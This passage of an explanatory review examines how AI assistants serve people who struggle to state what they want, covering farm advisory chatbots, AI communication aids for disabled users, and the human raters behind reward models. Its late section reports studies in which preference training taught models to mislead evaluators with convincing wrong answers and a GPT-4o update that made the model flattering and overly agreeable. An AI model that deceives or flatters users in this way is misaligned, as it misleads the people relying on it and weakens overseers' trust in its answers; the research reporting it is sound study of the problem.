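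A service that reaches people only through existing local networks may miss the people those networks already exclude. *Asking the right questions*, an account of discussions at the food policy research institute IFPRI, points out that farmers have long learned by watching and debating with their peers, and recommends building on this. It also warns that such networks have often excluded certain groups, above all women.

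### Waiting for the harvest

No randomised trial of these generative AI farm services appears to have published results on yields yet. The most striking figures come from Virtual Agronomist, which more than 87,000 farmers had used by February 2025. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025) report in *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* that its users described yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of non-users. Farmers who take up such a service may also have better land or more money for fertiliser, so the service may not have caused the whole difference.

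Evidence on older digital services is encouraging. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece, cites more than 15 randomised trials of text messages, videos and recorded voice advice, and an analysis of similar studies that found higher yields overall. Some early services had little effect. But most of these services send out prepared advice, so their results provide little evidence of how well a system handles a badly explained question.

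Several trials of AI advice are under way. The largest covers 600 villages in Kenya and will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income until March 2027. Researchers will help farmers install FarmerChat and give them some advice on writing queries (Abate, 2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*), so farmers who download the app by themselves could benefit less than those in the trial. A second FarmerChat trial, in 317 Ethiopian villages, began in June 2026 and runs to the end of 2027 (AEA RCT Registry, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*).

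If these trials find no effect, poor communication will be only one possible reason. Pethe (2026, *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*) imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies a pest in her maize but recommends a spray she can't afford. An assistant that first asked about her budget might have suggested something cheaper, if anything cheaper works. Half of the surveyed AIEP farmers who had not applied the advice said this was because they lacked money or the recommended supplies. To learn whether misunderstanding is the problem, researchers would need to record what farmers meant to ask as well as what they harvested.

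ASHABot answers health workers' questions. Before it went into use, two doctors rated samples of its answers 94% and 85% accurate. The field study then examined how ASHAs and nurses used the bot, but it did not measure what happened to patients, including whether they received the right care.

### What the records of a general chatbot can show

Companies that run general chatbots have far larger records than any of these projects. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI, Anthropic (2026) analysed one million conversations with its Claude models from a week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's messages and its own replies in each conversation. The country averages of these two estimates were closely correlated (0.925 across 117 countries), as were the averages for 50 US states (0.928).

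Anthropic suggests that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be", but the correlation doesn't show that people who write simply get worse answers. The measure is of reading difficulty, and a reply that needs fewer years of schooling may be exactly right for its reader. A health chatbot that answered the woman in Denmark in university-level prose would help her less, even though it would score higher on this measure.

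The subject of a conversation also affects how much education is needed to understand both the requests and the replies. In Anthropic's data, both required about 13.8 years of education when the subject was help with software, and between 9.1 and 9.4 years when it was everyday personal matters. If three-quarters of one country's conversations were about software and the rest about personal matters, and another country had the reverse shares, the average would be about 12.7 years in the first country and 10.4 in the second, for both requests and replies. The levels of requests and replies would therefore be correlated across countries even if Claude ignored how people phrased their requests.

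By its own assessment, Claude completed a smaller share of tasks in countries where messages needed more education to understand, perhaps because people there attempted harder things. Among US states, it completed a larger share where messages needed more education, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for other differences. Country averages can also hide what happens to individuals, since a country's least educated users might get excellent answers while its average stays the same.

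Claude may well match its users' style, sometimes to their disadvantage, but experiments that vary the wording of the same task are much better evidence of this than records of use. Those records also cover only people who use the product. Claude use per person rises steeply with national income, and Anthropic suggests that early users in poorer countries tend to be technical people or students, so the bean farmer in Embu is unlikely to be among them.

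## Studies with disabled and older users

A person with advanced paralysis may know exactly which sentence they want to say but need more than a minute to spell it out with their eyes. They know the subject and have decided what to say, so expressing it is almost their only obstacle. The farmers and health workers often faced several obstacles at once, which made it hard to tell which one a chatbot had failed to overcome. Research on communication aids comes closer to isolating a single obstacle, though some of the most detailed studies involve only one or two disabled people.

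### From a few letters to a sentence

*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary speech, at over 150 words a minute, with communication aids that may produce as few as two. By the time the user finishes a sentence, the other people in the conversation may have changed the subject. A language model can help by guessing the whole sentence from a small part of it.

Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) ran an early test, *The less I type, the better*, in which 12 users of communication aids tried a model that expanded short messages. If someone asked how it was going and the user typed "OK", the model might offer four replies, including "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". Participants thought this could save them time and effort, but wanted the phrases to sound like them. The replies also differ in meaning, and "I'm doing well, thanks" would be false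 for someone who typed "OK" on a bad day.

Google's SpeakFaster requires more input from the user and guesses less. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues built it for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and describe it in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (2024). Suppose a man's sister is looking for his kitten, and he wants to tell her "I saw him play in the bedroom".

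1. He types the first letter of each word, "ishpitb", by looking at keys on a screen.
2. A language model uses these letters and the conversation so far to propose five full sentences.
3. If his sentence is among them, he selects it and the device speaks it.
4. If the closest is "I saw him play in the backyard", he selects that sentence and then the wrong word, and a second model offers other words that begin with *b*.
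5. If nothing is close, he spells out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the first model tries again. In the worst case, he spells every word.

The sentence has 29 characters, including spaces. He needs eight actions if the model finds it at once, and 11 if he has to replace "backyard". Both sentences fit his letters and his sister's question, but the one with "backyard" would send her outside. A device that spoke its best guess without asking could save him a few actions, but he could then have to write a whole new sentence to correct a mistake.

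Two men with ALS tested SpeakFaster against their usual eye-controlled keyboard. The table gives their speeds in words per minute.

| | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|
| First man, copying set sentences | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, in his own words | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man, in his own words | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The first man's gain in his own words could be due to chance. The second man's figures compare 27 phrases from test conversations with 856 from his daily life, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

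With only the initials, the first list of five contained the right sentence for 78% of the sentences the first man copied and 67% of those he composed. When he asked for a replacement word while composing, the right one appeared only 21% of the time. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower rates to differences between his vocabulary and the text used to train the models. In a simulation, initials were enough for about two-thirds of sentences when the model was given the earlier conversation, and for about half as many when it wasn't.

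In the simulation, an ideal user needed about 34 actions for every 100 characters, compared with 52 on an ordinary predictive keyboard. Real users saved less effort, partly because they made mistakes and changed their minds.

Nineteen people without disabilities tried SpeakFaster on a phone. They were 13% faster on average when copying sentences, but 10% slower when composing their own. Reading the suggested sentences took them three to six times as long as pressing a key. The saved keystrokes justify that delay for someone who needs several seconds to select each letter, but not for someone who types quickly. Tests on non-disabled people can therefore mislead researchers about who benefits, but they remain common. *LowKeyEMG* (2025), for example, describes a system that turns muscle signals into text with only a few keys. It could help people with paralysis, but its developers tested it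 on healthy participants.

Other aids turn keywords into sentences. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4 kept all three given keywords in 94% of its sentences, and Llama 3 did so in 78%. Llama 3 left out all three in 9% of its sentences, but repeated attempts reduced this to 2%.

Keeping the keywords does not guarantee the right meaning. From "mother", "call" and "doctor", a model could write "My mother called the doctor" or "Please call my mother's doctor". Both would get full marks on this test, although the first describes a past call and the second is a request to make one.

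### When the word itself won't come

Initials and keywords help only people who can find the word. About a third of stroke survivors have aphasia, which can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one of 11 people with aphasia recalled saying "Monday" when she wanted to meet on a Wednesday. She knew which day she meant, but a program predicting the rest of her sentence would have started from the wrong one.

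Participants described how people close to them fill such gaps. One kept repeating "grad" until someone offered "graduation". Another said "coffee" when he could not find the word "sugar", and his mother understood. A husband asks his wife questions such as "Do you mean chicken?" These questions work because she can recognise the right word even when she cannot produce it. DiscoverLLM's simulated users could similarly recognise what they wanted even when they could not state it.

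An assistant could copy the husband's method, but a written list of five sentences would suit only some of these users. Four of the 11 reported that they could read no more than phrases. Several relied on pictures, and some wanted slow audio they could replay. Mao and colleagues built four prototypes with features such as visual checks of meaning and help with grammar. Participants found them promising, although the output sometimes did not match what they meant.

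One of the 11 participants, a man who speaks in phrases and reads and writes only a few words, was interviewed alongside his mother. She said that he sends emojis instead of typing and that she often has to question him repeatedly to learn what he needs. Her account is valuable evidence about the work his conversation partners do but weaker evidence about what he would want from an AI system, and an aid designed around her answers might suit her better than him.

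Many stroke survivors also have trouble using one hand, which makes speaking to a device attractive. Developers usually judge speech recognition by its *word error rate*:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person spoke. Suppose a man who stutters says "I I I want to call my my doctor", and the software writes "I want to call my doctor". It has dropped three of nine words, for an error rate of 33%, but the message is what he meant. If a fluent speaker says the six-word version and the software writes "daughter" instead of "doctor", the error rate is only 17%, but the call goes to the wrong person.

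Some speech recognisers add fluent phrases that nobody spoke, for example during a silence, and people with aphasia often pause to search for a word. These phrases can be especially misleading because, unlike nonsense, they may not look like errors.

Training a recogniser on a person's own recordings can help it learn how they pronounce words, but not what they meant to say. A perfect transcript of the woman's appointment would still contain "Monday". To catch that mistake, an assistant would need other information, such as the fact that her group always meets on Wednesdays, and would then need to ask her which day she means.

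### A model trained on one person's words

Participants in the 2023 test wanted suggestions in their own style. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes what that involved for one user. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used communication aids for over a decade, logged his side of face-to-face conversations for seven months. His team trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on the 19,764 messages, and he then spent three months using an app that suggested how to continue after almost every word.

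He accepted words from the model in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. Most often he took a single word, but the average was 7.5 and the maximum was 55. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with accepted suggestions and 31.4 without. But speeds varied enormously, and the messages the model could complete were probably the predictable ones, so the suggestions may not have caused the whole difference. He also types on a full keyboard, far faster than the two men with ALS.

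The model imitated the user's way of speaking well. It switched between English and Argentine Spanish mid-sentence, as he does, and it could summarise his research. It was much worse at following what he was doing. When he helped a friend fix some code, its suggestions were wrong or irrelevant in 66 of 68 messages. While he hurried through an airport, he rejected all 130.

One likely reason is that the app gave the model only the message he was typing, not the conversation before it. The team had found no reliable way to tell where one conversation ended and the next began. The same limitation may explain why the model brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at work. The model had information about his background but not about when he would choose to mention it.

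The model also learned from a more polite version of Weinberg than the one his friends know. He noticed himself avoiding swear words and dark jokes because the app was recording them, and he once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbour. An automatic filter then removed another 269 messages. *Aging Up AAC* (2024), a study of communication apps for autistic adults, warns that users do not want every conversation recorded to train a shared model. Preserving a person's style therefore means giving up some privacy, which some users will refuse to do.

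### Whose words are they?

Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, warn that an aid that completes people's words may end up speaking in their place. They compare some uses of language models with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Blind tests showed that the words came overwhelmingly from the helper.

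They use ChatGPT to illustrate the danger. In one example, it replied to remarks about rain and a pub quiz with no input from a user, so the replies were friendly and fluent but didn't express anyone's opinions. In another, it made small talk based on a short profile of a woman who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City. A carer could write such a profile in good faith and get it wrong, and strangers would then hear the carer's guesses as if the woman had said them herself.

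The comparison with facilitated communication fits these examples well but SpeakFaster poorly. When people copied set sentences with SpeakFaster, they could see the target and the model could not, much as in the blind tests that exposed that method. The 19 non-disabled testers ended up with under 3% of words wrong on average, about the same accuracy as with an ordinary keyboard, so the message must have come from them. Developers could use the same test to check how much of a message the user controls, since an aid that writes whole replies by itself would fail it.

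One safeguard is to offer users a choice, as SpeakFaster does with its five sentences. A list protects the user only if it includes the right sentence or if rejecting all the options is easy. Frisch and colleagues suggest that tired users may increasingly accept long predictions. They see this as a way to save effort, but users may also settle for a sentence that is only close to what they meant because correcting it would be painful.

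Another safeguard is for the system to speak only what the user has confirmed. Weinberg's app went further and let him accept a suggestion up to any word he chose. Even so, while describing a study, he accepted "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which was accurate but not something he had planned to say. He felt it still expressed what he meant, and people often adopt a better phrase when a friend supplies one. But a usage log could not show whether he agreed with the phrase or simply gave in, because the click would be the same.

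Confirmation also came too late for people who read Weinberg's screen as he typed, because they sometimes mistook the model's suggestions for his words before he had accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." *Let's look before we leap*, a paper from AssistiveWare, a company that makes communication aids, raises the worry that people will unfairly doubt whether users wrote their own messages. Such doubt can silence users, just as bad suggestions can. Hiding suggestions from onlookers could reduce the confusion, but Weinberg shows people his screen because it keeps the conversation moving.

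Personal style is the weakest safeguard. It prevents bland replies like those in the pub quiz, but it can also make a wrong message more convincing, because the message may sound exactly like Weinberg even when it isn't what he wanted to say.

All these protections depend on the user understanding the options. Both men with ALS had normal cognitive abilities, and Weinberg and colleagues limit their conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments. The results therefore provide little evidence about people with intellectual disabilities, who are most at risk of having someone else's words attributed to them. A person who always picks the first sentence on the list may not agree with it. Showing the same options in a different order, or as pictures, would be a simple way to check.

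Griffiths and colleagues add that children who are still learning language may not yet know what they want to say. They describe a speech therapist who uses a photograph to help a child tell a story. She asks how the child felt that day, who the story is about and who else is in the picture, and the child answers "nervous", "me" and "mom". A model could turn those words into a polished paragraph, but the child would lose the chance to work out what happened and how to tell it. A tool that treats the child's difficulty in expressing themselves as only a typing problem may therefore do harm.

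Counting words per minute would miss all of this. Frisch and colleagues propose that users review their own messages and rate how accurate each one was and how much control they had over it. Only the user can judge whether a sentence said what they meant, so these ratings seem a better measure than speed or acceptance. However, they rely on memory and again exclude people who cannot review a log.

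### Not knowing what to ask

Some disabled users are articulate but lack knowledge of the subject. In *Touching or Chatting*, He, McCracken and colleagues (2026) taught 12 blind or partially sighted adults, most with degrees, to understand two unfamiliar kinds of chart: a violin plot, whose width shows how common each value is, and a clustered heatmap, a shaded grid that groups similar rows. Participants had written instructions and a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 for both charts, and a raised plastic model for one.

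Participants could ask the chatbot questions while learning, but four asked nothing about either chart and five asked about only one. Most of them said the instructions were clear enough, yet fewer than a third of the whole group's answers in the test that followed were fully correct. One woman found the violin plot difficult but asked nothing "because I don't know what to ask it". She thought she would have had the same trouble with a human teacher.

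Eleven of the 12 participants preferred learning with the plastic model, and several said it helped them ask better questions later. One woman asked about extremes, averages and ranges for the chart she had touched, but asked only broad or off-target questions about the other chart. However, the model did not improve scores on the test of understanding, where 30% of answers were fully correct with it and 32% without it. With so few people, the study could have missed a real benefit, and participants may also have overestimated their understanding.

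Asking good questions was not always enough either. One man asked the chatbot several precise questions about the branching lines that join similar rows in the heatmap. It answered them with technical details but did not identify the mistake behind them, which was his belief that every row should connect directly to every other row. He remained confused. The interviewers worked out his mistake, and when they explained that rows first form small groups, which then merge into larger ones, he understood immediately.

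He and colleagues recommend that assistants suggest questions and check what learners understand. Li, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Elders*, designed a chatbot along these lines for a retirement community in Seattle. Of the residents surveyed there, 85% wanted to learn more about the available technology, but at most 12% actively used it. The chatbot's home screen lists topics such as the day's menu and how to set a phone reminder. After a resident picks one, GPT-3.5 writes three follow-up questions to choose from, so the resident hardly has to type.

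The evidence for the chatbot is very thin. Two residents tried an earlier version based on ChatGPT, and both looked up the menu and added an event to a calendar. The researchers chose these tasks, so the trial did not test whether residents could work out what to ask. After interviewing a board member and one enthusiastic resident, the team invented three characters to represent everyone else and wrote 20 short descriptions of what such people might need. That is a reasonable way to start a design, but the people least likely to use the chatbot had no direct say.

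The chatbot also shows emergency contacts if a resident mentions severe symptoms. This helps a resident who doesn't know what to mention only if one of the three suggested questions covers those symptoms.

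## Audits of the human ratings behind reward models

A man who types with his eyes can reject a sentence that isn't what he meant, but companies often train general assistants on ratings from people who did not need the answers themselves. These ratings train a reward model, whose scores shape how the assistant answers everyone. If people who read with difficulty, write in a dialect or know little about the subject rarely rate answers, or rate answers they cannot check, the assistant may learn to give answers that suit other people.

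### One score for everyone

Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* for the request *x*, and *r* is the reward, the score that the model gives an answer to that request. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that 73% of raters will prefer *A* if *A* scores one point higher, and 88% if *A* scores two points higher. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

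The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose *A* is a full page of advice about headaches, and *B* is two short sentences and a question. Nine raters in ten read easily and prefer *A* 70% of the time. The tenth finds reading hard and prefers *A* 10% of the time. Together they prefer *A* 64% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the reward model scores *A* about 0.58 higher. An assistant trained to earn high scores will favour *A* for everyone, including people who find reading hard.

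An assistant that always gave *A* would match its users' choices 64% of the time. If it could tell users who read easily from those who find reading hard, and gave each group the answer it usually prefers, it would match 72% of the time. Recruiting more raters who find reading hard would not solve this, because once they made up over a third of the pool, *B* would win and the people who read easily would get the answer they like less.

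Pooling ratings does less damage when the two groups write their requests differently, because the reward depends on the request. A reward model could learn that short answers suit a certain style of request if enough people who write that way had also rated answers. But a seven-word request about a headache contains very little information about the person who wrote it.

### Who does the rating

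OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates ranked several answers to users' requests, and OpenAI chose people partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Selecting for agreement makes the data more consistent, but it could also exclude people who have a good reason to judge an answer differently, such as finding it hard to read. The contractors marked the user's intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test requests, where they could only guess which answer the user would have wanted.

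An earlier OpenAI project, *WebGPT* (2021), trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Most of its raters had a degree, because the answers were difficult to judge, and five contractors supplied about half of the data.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to widen the pool. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and compared them with the raters in earlier projects:

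| Raters | People who gave details | No university degree | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 | 10.5% | Philippines, Bangladesh, US and others |
| Anthropic's main raters, 2022 | 28 | 17.9% | US only |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 40.8% | 38 countries |

PRISM's participants wrote their own requests and rated answers from up to four models at a time. Each rater was therefore also the user and knew what the request meant, which removes one weakness of paid rating.

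The sample is less varied than the number of countries makes it sound. Nearly half of the participants lived in the United States or Britain. Nineteen were born in Nigeria, nine in India and one in Kenya, but none lived in those countries. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required fluent English and a laptop or desktop computer. All the eligible people on the site in Africa lived in South Africa. The bean farmer in Embu, who asks her question by phone in Swahili, could not have taken part.

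Forty-three of the 1,500 participants had not finished secondary school, and seven described their English as basic despite the language requirement. The researchers warn in their paper that English-speaking crowdworkers still dominate the sample.

HUMAINE, a much larger dataset, provides even less information about education. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once and pick the better one. They balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and politics, but left education and social class to future work.

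In HUMAINE's analysis, age divided people's preferences most. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. A ranking based on young users would therefore mislead a developer about older ones. Education might divide people just as much, but the analysis cannot show whether it does.

The study's quality control may also have discouraged the users who matter most here. A language model checked for signs of low effort, including single-word messages, and participants who received three warnings had to leave. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed this way, but the warnings presumably led some of the remaining participants to write more than they normally would. A filter like this cannot distinguish someone who is bored from someone who types "yes" because writing a whole sentence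 in English is hard.

Neither PRISM nor HUMAINE measures how well people read or write. PRISM comes closest by recording years of schooling and self-rated English, but these are only rough guides. For example, a migrant with a degree may still read the local language poorly. The work required of participants also excludes some people. PRISM kept each answer to about 50 words, but participants still had to read a consent form, fill in a survey and compare four answers on a screen.

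### What developers disclose

Researchers know much less about the people who rate answers for today's commercial assistants. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched public documents up to August 2025 on six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for answers to ten questions about how the companies align their models. The documents mostly describe the raters' task and give few details of how the companies chose and trained raters, or how raters' backgrounds might have influenced the results. Chalkidis particularly criticizes recent releases, which often do not disclose how the company collected human feedback.

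Human ratings may also make up a shrinking share of training. Chalkidis notes that developers increasingly use answers and judgements from language models instead. This may not solve the problem, because a model that learned what people like from earlier ratings could pass on the same gaps.

Outsiders can audit only published datasets and reward models that anyone can download. The private datasets and reward models behind the largest assistants could be better or worse.

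### Scores for African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 downloadable reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. A model was correct if it scored the better answer higher. The researchers then used a set of rules to translate the requests and answers into African American English, and repeated the test.

Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average (from about 78% to 74%) and by 7 points at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

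The models seem to have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. A general penalty for dialect would not explain this result, because both answers were in dialect and would have lost points equally. Mire and colleagues suggest that the shortage of African American English in reward models' training data is part of the reason, and a dialect classifier found little of it there.

But odd-looking text could also have confused the models. Speakers of the dialect rated earlier output from the same rule-based translation method 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

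A further test by Mire and colleagues compared the scores that each model gave to the same text in standard English and African American English. With machine translations, all 17 models scored standard English higher. With 2,365 pairs, mostly from Twitter, in which people had written the African American English version, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. The first result may therefore be largely due to clumsy translation. The human-written pairs are not an ideal test either, because they are mostly social media posts with no request attached, whereas reward models learn to score responses to requests.

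All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English replies when the request was in dialect. It is less clear whether this harms anyone. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used standard English more desirable than one that used the dialect, and trusted it more. A speaker may want the assistant to understand the dialect without imitating it.

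That makes the accuracy test the most relevant to intent alignment, but both the requests and the answers were translated into the dialect, whereas assistants usually reply in standard English. A more realistic test would pair requests written by speakers of the dialect with ordinary answers, and ask those speakers which answer they prefer. It could also help explain why the shopping agent did worse for them, since a poor reward model is only one possible cause.

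### Whose opinions score highest

Elle studied whose opinions reward models resemble by giving seven downloadable reward models questions from American opinion surveys. The study converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, as if the model were a crowd of respondents, and compared these with the real answers of 60 groups of people.

The overall match between models and people depended mainly on the model. But the models tended to match the same groups best, most closely people from the American South with less formal education. This seems surprising if most raters are graduates.

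One possible explanation is that the scores were often close together. If a question has four answers and a reward model hardly distinguishes between them, the percentages will all be near 25%. Those percentages resemble the answers of any group whose members disagree, and differ most from the answers of a group that leans strongly one way. The worst matches were with certain religious groups and people with more extreme politics, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

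Even real agreement would be weak evidence that a reward model serves these people. The model could share a group's political opinions and still give a higher score to a page they cannot read than to a short answer they can.

Elle also tried putting a description of a person, such as their sex, before each question. This did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions, and most models matched better without it. Telling an existing reward model that the user left school early is therefore unlikely to make it score answers as that user would. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

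### When one rater gives several answers

Reward models are trained as if each rating recorded a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every rating does, partly because people often form a preference only when asked for one. They searched the PRISM dataset for pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly the same answer to nearly the same request. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

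Ghafouri and colleagues think people have no real preference about a greeting and give a number because the task demands one. They looked closely at 44 of the conflicting pairs, which had identical text. They classed 25 as cases of no preference, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, and one as a real preference that had not yet settled.

Some of these cases have a simpler explanation. PRISM often showed several answers side by side, so a rater could reasonably give the same greeting 100 beside three poor answers and 10 beside three good ones. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) trained models on the same ratings but compared scores only within a single turn of a conversation. Reward models usually learn from such comparisons too, so changes in how a rater uses the scale from one conversation to the next do less damage than the greeting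 example suggests.

The inconsistent ratings in another dataset, PluriHarms, are harder to explain away. Its 100 raters scored requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

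These inconsistencies skewed the overall ratings. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. For example, suppose 45 of 100 raters call a request harmful. If 50 inconsistent raters are removed, and only 15 of them had called it harmful, then 30 of the remaining 50 call it harmful, which is now a majority.

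A filter like this could also remove raters who are unsure or who read with difficulty, because a consistency check cannot distinguish them from people clicking at random. This is an inference, not a finding by Ghafouri and colleagues. The two reactor requests use different technical phrases, so someone who reads slowly might understand one and miss the point of the other. Someone who knows little about reactors might honestly answer 40 one time and 70 another.

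They found that raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained very little of their inconsistency, which is some evidence against this worry. But people who take on rating work presumably read well enough to do it, so the test could miss a problem that mainly affects people who read less well.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. They propose changing the task when it is at fault. In opinion surveys, for example, adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the pattern of answers. Letting raters say they cannot judge would at least separate doubt from carelessness, and a developer could then find out what confused the raters.

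### Approving what one cannot check

Raters can also firmly and sincerely prefer a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied this by giving people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Preference learning made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The models are old now, but training for approval still rewards convincing wrong answers when answers are hard to check. The evaluators in the study were also looking for mistakes, which ordinary users may not do.

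In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering and too quick to agree. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Early tests with users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

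One advantage of a thumbs-up over a paid rating is that it comes from the person who made the request, but that person usually gives it before acting on the reply. Someone with a sudden, severe headache might well approve of advice to rest, and the approval would enter the training data before anyone knew the outcome.

A later experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar tendency under controlled conditions. It trained versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 on PRISM's ratings and invited 530 of the original participants to talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred the versions trained on ratings to the original Llama. Those versions were also wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. The researchers worry about the long-term effects of these traits, which a session of about 52 minutes could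 not show.

HUMAINE's participants also had trouble judging safety. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety. Whatever the cause, these overall preferences are weak evidence that the preferred model is safer.

### Learning each person's preferences

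If pooling hides what a minority wants, a developer could try to learn each person's preferences separately, as one of the models in PRISM-X did. During training, the software learned a code for each rater, as long as ten words or word parts, and put it before that person's requests. Each code combined shared components, so data from one rater could help with others who had similar tastes.

The personalised version, which used individual codes, did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. Fewer than 50 ratings per person may be too few to learn from, or most participants may have wanted much the same things. Kirk, Liu and colleagues also point out that a pooled model can pick up some differences between people from the requests they write.

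The method offers even less to someone who has never rated anything. That person gets a generic code that represents what raters have in common, so the woman in Denmark would again be using the pooled model.

Another model in the experiment received a written description of each participant, based on either their demographic details or a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings. Participants liked this model less than the two trained on ratings. Asked about personalisation in general, they favoured methods that ask for their preferences directly over those that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. However, most could express themselves in fluent English, and people who find writing hard might prefer the assistant to infer some things.

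Direct questions do not always produce a complete answer either. The researchers showed participants their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, written about two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. When allowed to edit it, 47% made changes. Some only corrected the wording, but others added exceptions, removed rules or asked for new behaviour, such as clarifying questions. Seeing their old description apparently helped some people notice what they had left out.

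### Choosing raters by lottery

Sana and colleagues try to make the rater pool more representative. They use *sortition*, the method that citizens' assemblies use to choose members by lottery while meeting quotas for traits such as age and gender. They drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's raters that roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including education, and trained a model only on the panel's ratings.

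This discards about 90% of the data, so they also tried an alternative that keeps every rater but gives some more influence. It minimises

$$L=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

where *L* with the subscript *i* is the average training error on rater *i*'s comparisons, and *π* is the chance that the lottery would pick that rater. People from groups that are scarce in the pool have a higher chance of selection, so their ratings count for more.

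Sana and colleagues evaluated the models against 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 used these principles to rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions. The panel's model beat the one trained on all the ratings in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat it in 52.0%.

The gap between those two figures makes it doubtful that better representation explains most of the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted formula equals the panel's training error averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representation were the main cause, the weighted model should have beaten an even split by more than two points. The panel's model also differed in that it was trained on a tenth as many comparisons, each repeated about ten times as often, and depended on a single draw of the lottery.

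The researchers retrained the panel's model with fewer steps, and it still came first. But they did not compare it with a model trained on ratings from 145 people chosen at random, without quotas. That comparison would be the clearest way to isolate the effect of representation.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the United States and 27 came from Britain, so British members could have filled places meant for Americans. The study also used a language model as the judge, so it does not show that Americans would prefer the result.

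### What a representative panel would still not know

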